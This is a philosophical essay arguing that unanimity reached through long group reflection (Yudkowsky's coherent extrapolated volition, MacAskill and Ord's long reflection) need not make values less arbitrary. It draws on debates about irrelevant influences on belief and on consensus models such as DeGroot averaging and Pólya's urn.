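# Why agreement reached by a reflecting group may not make its values less arbitrary

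## The argument that a group's long reflection makes values less arbitrary

Several proposals in moral philosophy and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) would settle what to value by asking what people would agree on after reflecting for a very long time. The people might be a committee, everyone now alive, or a civilisation thinking for thousands of years. Their present opinions are only a starting point, because they rest partly on ignorance, haste, and where each person happened to grow up. Proponents hope that reflection removes these influences, and it is natural to take agreement at the end as a sign that it has. A value is arbitrary if it was settled by factors that are not reasons for it and that could as easily have produced a rival value. How much a group's members disagree is therefore different from how arbitrary their shared values are,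 but one argument infers that the values have become less arbitrary because the members disagree less.

### Reflection and idealisation

The best-known account of moral reflection is reflective equilibrium, a method the political philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. A person begins with her considered judgments, the moral views she holds with some confidence when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Suppose she is drawn to the principle that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, but also judges that a sheriff may not hang an innocent man to calm a mob. She can drop the principle, amend it, or decide that her judgment about the hanging was mistaken. She keeps adjusting until her principles and judgments fit. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, she must also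 consider rival principles, the arguments for them and any relevant psychology or economics, though nobody could do this in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls was responding to the worry that people's moral views depend on accident. Catherine Elgin, who has developed her own version of the method, writes that what people actually accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality".

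Idealisation replaces a person's actual views with those she would have if she were better informed, more reflective and so on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and a friend who hands him box A has not helped him. The same reasoning applies when people are mistaken about their own motives. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online exposition of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a person who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of the goodness of his heart, but who would change his mind if he could see how much bitterness towards their wearers lay behind it. Larger idealisations are harder to interpret. Yudkowsky also imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer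 who has never heard of AI, what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and if those years had gone slightly differently, he would probably write a different AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies idealisation to everybody at once. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He meant this as a starting point, which could be replaced if people under those conditions would want something else.

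Fred looking into the boxes is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way and prefer it if they had another week to think. To illustrate the wish to be a better person, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also hopes to hate nobody one day, and without his hatred he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

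CEV is a proposal about a group, not just a sum of separate people, because it imagines people growing up together. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the ways people change one another's minds, rather than model the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell. He wanted this partly for realism and partly because he thought that some social forces make people kinder. But he did not want to include every social force. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might exclude some, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. The proposal therefore requires a judgment about which ways of changing each other's minds count as growing up.

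Yudkowsky introduced three measures, which he called ad hoc, for judging how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on chance events or on facts nobody knows, his volition about bananas is spread across several outcomes. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it is to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

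Coherence then determines what the AI may do. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are neither muddled nor spread and no strong disagreement counters them. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Steering the world into one narrow future requires more agreement than ruling a narrow future out. Before finishing the text, Yudkowsky moved these rules about influence out of the AI's required starting design because he feared that a need for near-unanimity would entrench the programmers' first attempt. Where wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave matters open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, after extrapolation, might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the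 AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

### The long reflection

In the long reflection, people would work out their values themselves, over real time, whereas CEV would have a machine predict what they would conclude. The idea comes from the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and MacAskill described it in two podcast interviews excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then put off irreversible steps, such as settling other stars in one particular way, while it worked out what is of value. In one interview MacAskill suggested perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other a million years, which he thought a short delay compared with how long civilisation might last.

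MacAskill's case for waiting is based on past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold mistaken views as grave as Aristotle's. In *What We Owe the Future*, he contrasts "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" values with open-minded and exploratory ones, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). If any values are going to be locked in, he wants the open-minded and exploratory ones to guide the future.

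Ord's version appears in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In the passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that once humanity is safe, it can take its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". Until then, "The rest can wait." A reviewer of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts this, and thinks the book itself raises ethical debates that people have to settle now. Leaving most moral questions to the long reflection also means that any accident that shapes the reflection will shape what comes after it.

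MacAskill hopes the reflection will lead different value systems to converge on a goal, though he allows that it might end in compromise, with different parts of civilisation devoted to different values. He also connects agreement with moral truth. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealism denies this. In the interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill says that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. This is reasoning from truth to agreement, and inferring truth from agreement requires the further premise that people would be unlikely to agree if there were no truth to find.

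### From one person's accidents to a group's agreement

The reason to involve a group is that one person's reflection, however careful, seems to end in a place that depends on luck. The woman who considered the sheriff's case is an example. She might well have explained her horror away if she had spent ten years committed to maximising happiness before she heard of the case, but she might never have adopted that principle if she had heard of the case first. Her upbringing supplied many of the judgments she began with, and her temperament affects which of them she will give up under pressure. In any of these histories, she could reach equilibrium, with principles that fit her judgments, and have no inconsistency left from which she could tell that she had gone wrong.

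Rawls conceded much of this. He accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that her starting judgments or "the course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. There is also some experimental support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. An experiment on particular judgments cannot show that decades of reflection depend on order in the same way, but it does make it harder to assume that training removes the effect. Defenders of the method answer that someone who learns about order effects can allow for them, but she can do this only if she can tell which way her own history pushed her.

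A group seems to supply the variety of experience that one person reflecting alone lacks. Among ten billion people, somebody considered the sheriff case first. Some members question beliefs that others absorbed in childhood and never examined, because those beliefs seem odd to them. If accidents push different members in different directions, the combined influence of those accidents on the result should shrink as the group grows, much as errors do in the average of many measurements.

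Yudkowsky gives further reasons why people's wishes might cohere. Many disagreements come from different guesses about facts, from poor thinking, or from impulses people would rather not have, and he expects extrapolation to reduce all three. He also says that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. The Catholics and Protestants who hated each other in Belfast wanted opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well.

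Put together, these thoughts give the following argument.

1. The values that one person reaches by reflection depend on accidents such as her temperament, her upbringing and the order in which she met the arguments.
2. When many people reflect together for a long time, they challenge one another's accidents, and the accidents cancel out.
3. The members therefore come to agree.
4. If they agree, their result no longer depends on those accidents.
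5. So the group's values are less arbitrary than those a member would have reached alone.

Step 4 is the main question. If Anna and Ben had very different upbringings and separately reached the same values, we could reasonably infer that upbringing made no difference. In a group, though, Ben may hold a value because Anna does, and Anna may hold it because of her upbringing. Agreement means that the members' values match at the end of a single run (one complete course of the group's reflection). To know whether the result depends on accidents, we need to know what would have happened in other runs. The same people might reflect twice and reach unanimity both times, but on different values.

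The earlier steps can fail as well. Step 2 fails for any accident that all the members share, since nobody in the group can notice it. Step 3 fails if people go on disagreeing. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. MacAskill himself has become doubtful. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he co-wrote for Forethought, likens moral reflection to a partly random walk that may carry people further apart. But even if all these doubts were answered, and a group would end in complete agreement, that would not support step 4.

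Yudkowsky values coherence for reasons of fairness and caution, not because he thinks it makes values less arbitrary. He argues that programmers have no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else, and that people have less reason to fight over an AI that takes everyone's wishes into account. He says that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He also expects accidents to affect the outcome, and remarks that a bird chirping at the programmers' window may have a huge impact on humanity's destiny. Different starting designs might settle into different end points, each self-consistent and the best by its own standard, and he is content with that as long as the result is a nice place to live.

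Yudkowsky sounds closer to step 4 when he writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther with everyone else, and "call it the right answer". But this is the reply he himself would give after reflection, and he does not say that other people's agreement makes it right. Arbital likewise ties rightness to the speaker's extrapolated volition, and describes it as unlikely that all humans embody the same moral questions.

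Yudkowsky's definition of coherence partly guards against step 4, because it requires that wishes not be spread. If humanity would agree on something in only some of its possible futures, the AI should count that as spread and wait for people to decide, so agreement in a single run is not enough for CEV. This requirement covers accidents within the extrapolation but not the choice of how to extrapolate. He is willing to let the AI vary that choice by trying a different order of evaluation if the first one yields no coherent answer.

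## What it means to call a value arbitrary

Step 4 of the argument is hard to assess because people use the word "arbitrary" for several different complaints. Someone who calls a love of fox hunting arbitrary may mean that there is no good reason for it, that its defenders would feel otherwise if they had grown up in a city, or that it suits people who own horses. Agreement might remove one of these faults and leave the others. Five senses of the word are worth separating:

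- A value is *groundless* if no reason favours it over any of its rivals.
- A value is *contingent* if a different history would have given its holders another value, or none on the subject.
- A value is *insensitive* if the process that produced it did not track the reasons for and against it. A process tracks something if its outcome would have been different had that thing been different, so the outcome of an insensitive process does not depend on which value the reasons favour.
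- A value is *underdetermined* if the reasons rule out some options but leave it tied with at least one other, so that something besides a reason had to settle the choice.
- A value is *parochial* if it favours its holder's own position, for instance by counting certain people or places for more because they are the holder's own.

Groundlessness and underdetermination depend on what reasons there are. Contingency and insensitivity depend on how people came to hold the value, and parochialism depends on what the value favours. A value can therefore be arbitrary in one of these senses and not in another.

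### Cases that separate the five senses

While waiting for a late train, a student meets a retired mathematics teacher, who shows her Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If the train had been on time, she would never have formed an opinion on the matter. Her belief is contingent, but it is about as well grounded as a belief can be, because she followed the proof and could go through it again. It is also sensitive, though the definition needs adjusting to show this. We can't sensibly ask what she would have believed if there were finitely many primes, because that is impossible. But if the teacher had offered her a bad proof of something false, she would have had a fair chance of finding the gap. The definition needs the same adjustment for moral principles, since many philosophers think that the basic ones, if true at all, could not have been false.

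Suppose that all human beings, whatever their upbringing, found spirals faintly disgusting and so thought it wrong to put them on buildings. If biology fixed this preference, different parents or a different country would not have changed it. The preference would not be contingent among humans, but it might still be groundless. We might not have felt the disgust if we had evolved differently, so whether a value is contingent depends on how far back we allow history to vary. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, warns against treating every troubling influence as a matter of accident. If evolution had gone differently, there might be nobody like us to think otherwise, "perhaps because evolution quit at slugs". We could still share the worry behind evolutionary debunking arguments, that evolution gave us certain beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce and not because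 they were true.

Insensitivity is also different from groundlessness. A boy becomes honest because his father beats him whenever he lies. The father cares only about what the neighbours think, and in a village of smugglers he would have beaten the boy for telling the truth. The boy's honesty is not groundless, because there are good reasons to be honest, but those reasons had no part in making him honest.

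In the next case the process does respond to reasons, but they don't fully determine the result. A hospital has one kidney to give. Lena and Kofi need it equally urgently and have waited equally long, while Marek could manage for years without it. The doctors toss a coin between Lena and Kofi, and Lena wins. Their choice was underdetermined, but it was neither groundless nor insensitive, since they had good reason to prefer Lena to Marek and would have given Kofi the kidney without a toss if he had been sicker. Values may be underdetermined in the same way. Two people can agree that liberty and equality both matter, and that neither matters so much that the other counts for nothing, and still differ over how much of one to give up for the other. If no reason fixes the exact trade-off, temperament may decide it, as the coin decided between Lena and Kofi.

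A mother who cares more for her own daughter than for the girl next door holds a parochial value, but most people think she has excellent reasons for it. The taboo on spirals has no reason behind it, yet it is not parochial, because it favours nobody's position.

### Cohen's choice of Oxford

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic sentence is one whose truth we can apparently know just by knowing what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors." "Ophthalmologists are ill-humoured"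 is synthetic, because to know whether it is true we would also have to know something about ophthalmologists. W. V. O. Quine, at Harvard, doubted that the distinction was real, and Peter Strawson was among those who defended it at Oxford.

Cohen had read the articles for and against Quine and decided that Quine was wrong, rather than simply copying his teachers. But Quine's students had read the same articles and sided with him. Cohen found this disturbing because, as he wrote in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), the fact that he went to Oxford is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

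Cohen's belief was clearly contingent, but it was not obviously groundless, since he had arguments for it. The possibility that it was insensitive should have troubled him most. If students at each university came to agree with their professors whatever the merits of the case, then years of careful study had not made their beliefs depend on the merits.

He had the same worry about his politics. His upbringing was strongly political, and he compared it to a religious one. He knew that he held radical egalitarian views because his family and neighbours had instilled them in him, and that he might have absorbed less radical views, with equally good support, in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of Montreal instead of the working-class Jewish part. He turned the worry into what he called "the Argument", which runs roughly as follows:

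1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than its rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people who go on believing what they grew up believing can come to see that they do so because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people on the other side.
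4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen did not think this discredited everything that people learn as children. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round has better grounds than someone who grew up believing it is flat. He also was not sure that the Argument was sound, and he invited others to find the mistake.

### Whether an irrelevant cause should weaken a belief

One reply distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. Roger White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief, but it is also his reason for it. An upbringing is not a reason in this way, but a person whose upbringing led her to a belief can also have reasons for it. Martijn Boot, in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, uses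 this distinction against the third step of Cohen's Argument. Upbringing may explain how someone first came to a belief, but if she has since thought it through, her reasons may be what sustains it. People do change their minds on reflection. Hume gave up the Presbyterian faith he had inherited, and Kant gave up some of his early views after reading Hume. According to Boot, reflective believers will therefore deny that they lack good reasons, and so the Argument does not show them to be irrational.

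This is a fair point about irrationality, but it is weaker evidence that Cohen's belief was sensitive. Oxford gave him both the belief and much of his training in how to assess arguments about it, so the accident of studying there may also have shaped the reflection that was supposed to check the belief. Boot himself says that upbringing influences how people reflect as well as what they believe, and concludes that it is irrational to hold a belief from one's upbringing without any doubt.

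Perhaps reasonable people can differ. Boot reports an example that the political philosopher Brian Barry put to Cohen. Two people see the same play and agree on its merits and faults, but one gives more weight to the merits and likes it better. Something in their personalities or histories must explain the difference, and Barry did not see why that should make either of them irrational. Cohen answered that each could comfortably keep his opinion if he thought himself the better judge. But if they admitted that only their backgrounds differed, "the suspicion of irrationality persists". Barry's view resembles permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational response. Vavova answers that even if permissivism is true, a person can fall short of her own standards, for example through bias or wishful thinking, and that learning what influenced her can be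 evidence that she has.

White has a stronger argument for holding on to the belief. As Vavova describes his view, it must sometimes be legitimate to endorse our own reasoning from the inside, because otherwise we face a very general scepticism. The scepticism would follow from a rule that a person who learns of an irrelevant cause must give up her belief unless she can show, without relying on the reasoning that led her to it, that she is likely to be right. If we applied that rule to everything, I would have to stop trusting my senses and my reasoning, since I cannot show that either is reliable without using it. Ronald Dworkin went further and was willing to say that someone with good arguments can count it as luck that her upbringing inclined her towards them.

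Vavova's case for the other side rests on a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that they do, and you bring home a puppy for your grandmother. The experimenters then email you to say that they put subliminal cues in half the participants' videos to push them towards one reading of the data, and that every participant who saw the cues ended up believing what they suggested. They can't tell you which video you saw. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to get the video without the cues. A participant who had seen the cues would find that reply just as convincing.

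The experimenter also knows that someone might have primed her, but she can ignore the possibility because she has no evidence that anyone did, whereas you have evidence of an even chance that you were primed. Vavova infers that an irrelevant influence matters when it gives you good reason to think you are mistaken, and that you must judge this without relying on the belief in question or the arguments for it. This demands less than White feared. You have to lower your confidence when you have independent grounds for thinking you are unreliable, but you do not have to prove yourself reliable before you may believe anything.

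Under this principle, whether Cohen should have become less confident in his belief depends on what else he knew. He thought the two universities were equally good places to learn philosophy, and he still thought so after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, at least one of them was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was the other one. So he should have become less confident. But suppose he had known that Quine was so charismatic that students followed him like a guru, and that A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. Then he could have kept his belief, because he would have had a reason to trust Oxford more that did not assume Oxford was right about the distinction.

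I find Vavova's argument the more convincing of the two, since it explains why the reply about luck fails in the experiment without making all belief irrational. She grants that someone whose whole outlook rested on a single belief would have nothing left to judge it by if they set it aside, so her principle gives no guidance in that case. A civilisation that tried to assess its most basic values might be in a similar position. There may also be intermediate cases, such as the "gray cases" Seyed Mohammad Yarandi describes in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, in which learning of an irrelevant cause gives a person reason to worry but does not justify giving up the belief.

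White and Vavova also disagree about whether the worry would go away if everyone agreed, which matters more for a reflecting group. On White's view, as Vavova reports it, Cohen should be troubled because other intelligent people disagree with him. White considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any graduate students there would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks this is also a worry about disagreement. Vavova replies that people could have reason to doubt themselves even if nobody disagreed or would have disagreed. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would do "nothing to dissolve the worry that our cognitive faculties can't be trusted".

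White's view also offers little reassurance to a unanimous group. In his version of the story, the dissenters are missing only because Harvard happens to have no graduate students. Vavova adopts the philosopher Mogensen's term for such disagreement, "arbitrarily absent", and agrees with him that it can still be evidence of error. A group might likewise be unanimous only because the people who would have objected were never born or never joined the discussion.

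### A working definition

The most useful definition for judging a group's reflection combines insensitivity with contingency. On this definition, a value is arbitrary if something other than reasons settled it and could as easily have settled on a rival value. A late train led the student to Euclid's proof, but the proof settled what she believed, and the delay could not as easily have convinced her that the primes run out. If Cohen was right to suspect himself, his whim about Europe could as easily have led him to deny what he in fact believed. His belief would then be arbitrary, unlike the student's, although both depended on chance.

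The beaten boy's honesty is arbitrary on this definition even though honesty is good, so showing that a value is arbitrary does not show that it is wrong. His honesty may also stop being arbitrary if he grows up, thinks about it, and would have abandoned it had he found nothing in its favour. He would then be honest for those reasons rather than because he was beaten. "As easily" is a matter of degree. Cohen, who chose Oxford on a whim, was much more likely to have ended up at Harvard than someone whose family had gone to Oxford for five generations.

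The definition excludes the universal disgust at spirals, because nothing about people's lives could easily have given them a different attitude, though the disgust may be as groundless as any value could be. It also excludes parochial values that anybody in the same position would hold. Michael Smith uses "arbitrary" more widely, applying it to reasons that depend on whatever desires a person happens to start with. The definition does include the coin toss for the kidney, which nobody should object to. It also assumes that we can tell reasons from other influences, but people sometimes disagree about which is which. The woman who recoiled at the hanging of an innocent man may treat her horror as a reason against the principle of maximising happiness, while a committed utilitarian regards it as a reflex she ought to discount.

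### Whether agreement alone could help

Agreement does create a reason in the case of driving on the left. Before a country has any traffic rules, everyone has good reason to keep to the same side, but no reason to prefer the left to the right. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, each driver has good reason to do the same, to avoid collisions. Her choice is no longer underdetermined, and only agreement has changed it, since nobody has discovered any merit in the left. But she has no reason to think the left is a better side, and drivers in countries that keep right have an equally good reason to keep right. A country can also switch sides, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved its traffic from the left to the right. The country's choice therefore remains arbitrary, even though no sensible driver there would choose differently on her own.

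Agreement can make some values less arbitrary, such as the customs that determine what counts as a polite greeting or how long a widow wears black, because sharing them is most of the point. It is harder to see how agreement could do this for the view that the suffering of pigs matters very little. A farmer who shares that view with his neighbours will get along with them better, which gives him a reason to accept it, but their agreement has no bearing on how much the pigs' suffering matters. So a value that was groundless when one person held it will usually be groundless when everyone does, unless part of the reason for holding it is that others hold it too.

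The same is true of most ties. If all the doctors had come to favour Lena without finding any difference between her claim and Kofi's, the two claims would still have been equal.

Agreement cannot make a value's origin less contingent, because it does not change what would have happened if history had gone differently. But it can make the value harder to change. With no dissenters left, children hear only one view and nobody has to defend it. An outsider might then think people were bound to arrive at the value, when they have just stopped considering alternatives.

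If calling a value arbitrary means that it is insensitive to reasons, the reflection behind an agreement may make the value less arbitrary, but the agreement itself does not. Suppose the residents of two towns all come to oppose the death penalty. In the first town, they spent a year hearing from judges, prisoners and the families of murder victims, and dropped the arguments that did not hold up. In the second, a hypnotist gave them the view. Both towns agree completely. If the first town's value is less arbitrary, it is because of the hearings, which would have helped even if a third of the residents had remained unconvinced.

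Parochialism is the fault that agreement is most likely to reduce, at least among the people who take part. If Anna wants the district's only new well for her village and Ben wants it for his, they can't agree on where to put it unless at least one of them stops favouring their own side. They might choose a spot halfway between. But Ben might also just come to think that Anna's village deserves the well, which would leave Anna as parochial as before. Or they might agree only that everyone should stand up for their own village, and keep quarrelling about the well. And if they settle the matter by diverting a stream that a third village depends on, their agreement favours both their villages at the third's expense. When the group is a whole civilisation, the outsiders its agreement can harm include animals and people not yet born, who cannot take part in the discussion.

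## Why disagreement can vanish while arbitrariness stays

Disagreement is how far apart the members' final views are within one run. Arbitrariness, in the sense of contingency, is how far apart the end points are across runs that differ only in things irrelevant to what the group should value, such as who spoke first or who missed a meeting because of a cold.

Researchers can use simulations to repeat a process that a real civilisation goes through only once. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026), a mathematical study of networks that grow partly at random, simulates a group reaching consensus 200 times, with a new network each time, and compares the average result with a theoretical prediction. We would judge arbitrariness by how widely the 200 results scatter around that average.

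### Spread within runs and between them

The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight to give the interests of those who will live five hundred years from now, where 0 means none and 10 means as much as their own. Pick a run at random, then pick a member of the group at random. Call the run R and the member's final view X. According to the law of total variance, the variance of X is the average variance within runs plus the variance of the runs' averages:

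Var(X) = E[Var(X | R)] + Var(E[X | R])

Here E means "the average of" and the bar means "given". The term E[Var(X | R)] measures disagreement. The term Var(E[X | R]) measures arbitrariness in the contingent sense if the runs differ only in irrelevant ways.

Suppose half the runs end with everyone at 2 and half with everyone at 8. Every run is unanimous, so the variance within runs is 0. The overall mean is 5 and each run ends 3 points away from it, so the variance between runs is 3², or 9. Suppose instead that in every run half the members end at 2 and half at 8. Every run then averages 5, so the variance between runs is 0 and the variance within them is 9. The total variance is 9 in both cases. A pollster who questioned people from many runs without asking which run they came from could not tell the two cases apart. The members of a unanimous run can't learn much by questioning one another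 either, since everyone they could ask took part in the same run.

Many values do not fit on a scale, but we can draw the same distinction without one. We compare how likely two people from the same run are to disagree with how likely two people from different runs are to disagree. In the unanimous case above, two people from the same run never disagree, while two from different runs disagree half the time.

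We have to decide which differences between runs are irrelevant before we measure them. If one run ends at 8 because somebody found a mistake in an argument that people in the other runs accepted, its distance from the others is not a sign of arbitrariness. A variance of 0 between runs rules out only contingency, because a universal disgust at spirals could lead to the same groundless ban on them in every run.

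### Averaging opinions

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how people come to agree. The economists Golub and Jackson used it to study large groups in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). Each member has an opinion, expressed as a number, and a fixed set of weights for how much she listens to each person, herself included. In every round, she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before.

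Say three trustees of a charitable fund are discussing the weight of future people. Ruth starts at 0, Omar at 6 and Pia at 9. If each listens equally to all three, they all move to 5 in the first round and stay there. But suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.1 to each of the others'. Omar gives 0.4 to Ruth's, 0.5 to his own and 0.1 to Pia's, while Pia gives 0.4 to Ruth's, 0.1 to Omar's and 0.5 to her own. Their opinions then move as follows:

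| Round | Ruth | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.06 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.72 | 2.92 |
| Long run | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trustees again agree completely, but at 2.5 instead of 5. In this model, the final opinion is always a weighted average of the starting opinions, and each person's weight is their *influence*. A member's influence equals the sum of everyone's influence, including her own, with each multiplied by the attention that person pays her. Ruth's influence is 2/3, and Omar's and Pia's are 1/6 each. For Ruth, the sum is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3, as required. The end point is therefore 2/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 9 = 2.5.

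Perhaps the others listen to Ruth because she chairs the meetings, and the trustees drew lots for the chair. If Omar had been chair, and the weights had changed to match, they would have agreed on 5.5. With Pia, they would have agreed on 7. The variance of the three possible results is 3.5. The trustees' opinions had a variance of 14 before they talked, so adopting the original opinion of a randomly chosen trustee would have given a result with a variance of 14. Discussion reduced disagreement from 14 to 0 whoever was chair, but it reduced arbitrariness only from 14 to 3.5.

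Golub and Jackson suppose that there is a true answer and that each member's first opinion is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. Their main result is that as the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. Each person's error enters the consensus in proportion to her influence, so the errors cancel out only if nobody keeps a fixed share of the influence as the group grows. In the extreme case where everyone listens to one person alone, they all converge on her first opinion.

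A group can fail this condition even if its most influential member listens to everyone equally. Imagine a city of a million people, each of whom gives half her attention to her own opinion and half to the bishop's. The bishop listens equally to everybody, including himself. His influence on the final consensus is still about one third, and it would be the same in a city of a billion. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a group's consensus does not reliably approach the truth as the group grows if everyone gives a small set of prominent people, even indirectly, a share of attention that doesn't shrink toward zero. They also find that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it ends near the truth.

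Someone who doubts that there is a true answer about future people can still use this result. If nobody keeps much influence, two large groups drawn from the same population will end in nearly the same place, because both will end near the population's average, whereas two cities with different bishops may end in different places. But even a city with no bishop may miss that average if too few people start with opinions of their own. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to groups in which some members start with no opinion, and finds that networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test may reach a consensus that reflects only a fraction of what the members knew. Each starting opinion counts roughly according to how many people in the network are closer to it than to any other, with well-connected people counting for more. Few people have ever thought about whether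 insects matter morally, so a handful who raised the question might supply the opinions of a great many others.

### Accidents along the way

In DeGroot's model, the same starting opinions and weights always produce the same result, so accidents can affect only the starting point. In Pólya's urn, the same starting point can lead to different results because of random draws along the way. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya meant it as a model of infectious disease, among other things, but it also fits the spread of an opinion in a town where each newcomer asks one randomly chosen person which of two views she holds, and adopts it.

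The first ball is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The probability of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws n, a particular order with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. The probability of drawing k reds is the product of the two, 1/(n + 1). This is the same for every k, so every possible number of reds is equally likely.

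*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that, with probability 1, the share of red converges to a limit. The limit is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The first draw accounts for a third of that variance and the first ten draws for five sixths, however long the drawing continues. Economists call this effect "lock-in".

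If a thousand people each toss a fair coin, their share of heads has a variance of 1/4,000 across runs, so it lies between 47 and 53 per cent in about 95 per cent of them. The variance of the urn's share is more than 300 times as large. Yet anyone watching a single urn would see a share as steady as the coin tossers', say 71 per cent red year after year, and might easily suppose that something about red explained it.

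The law of total variance relates the two cases. If red counts as 1 and black as 0, the view of a newcomer picked at random from a long run has a variance of 1/4, the same as a coin toss. Among the coin tossers, nearly all of this variance is disagreement within the run. Among the newcomers, 1/6 is disagreement within the run and 1/12 is variation between runs, so copying one another has turned a third of the disagreement into arbitrariness.

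The newcomers still disagree, since a town at 71 per cent red has many people on the other side. Other models give each person an urn and let the urns affect one another. In *Stochastic Consensus and the Shadow of Doubt* (Macault 2022), each person starts with one ball, which stands for a hint about some fact and may be right or wrong. In every round, each person draws a ball from her urn and shows it to her neighbours, who add a ball of that colour to theirs. She passes on a claim rather than her degree of belief, so she sometimes repeats even a slight doubt as if it were an assertion. Macault proves that on any connected network all the urns settle on the same proportion, and that this proportion is random and could fall in any part of the range from 0 to 1. Some parts may be more likely than others, and a large group might end near the same place in most runs.

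*An urn model for opinion propagation on networks* (Melchionna, 2023) describes neighbours who talk and settle on one of two options, with probabilities that depend on their pooled leanings. Each then leans slightly further towards the option they settled on. Melchionna proves that everyone in a connected network ends with the same leaning, which is a random number. The result can be worked out exactly for a network of two people, Tariq and Helen. Tariq leans 90 per cent towards option U, Helen leans 90 per cent towards V, and each starts with a store of experience equal to two conversations. Their pooled leaning then behaves exactly like Pólya's urn. The gap between them starts at 80 percentage points, falls to 16 after eight conversations and to 2 after seventy-eight, and keeps shrinking towards zero. But the leaning they come to share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per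 cent.
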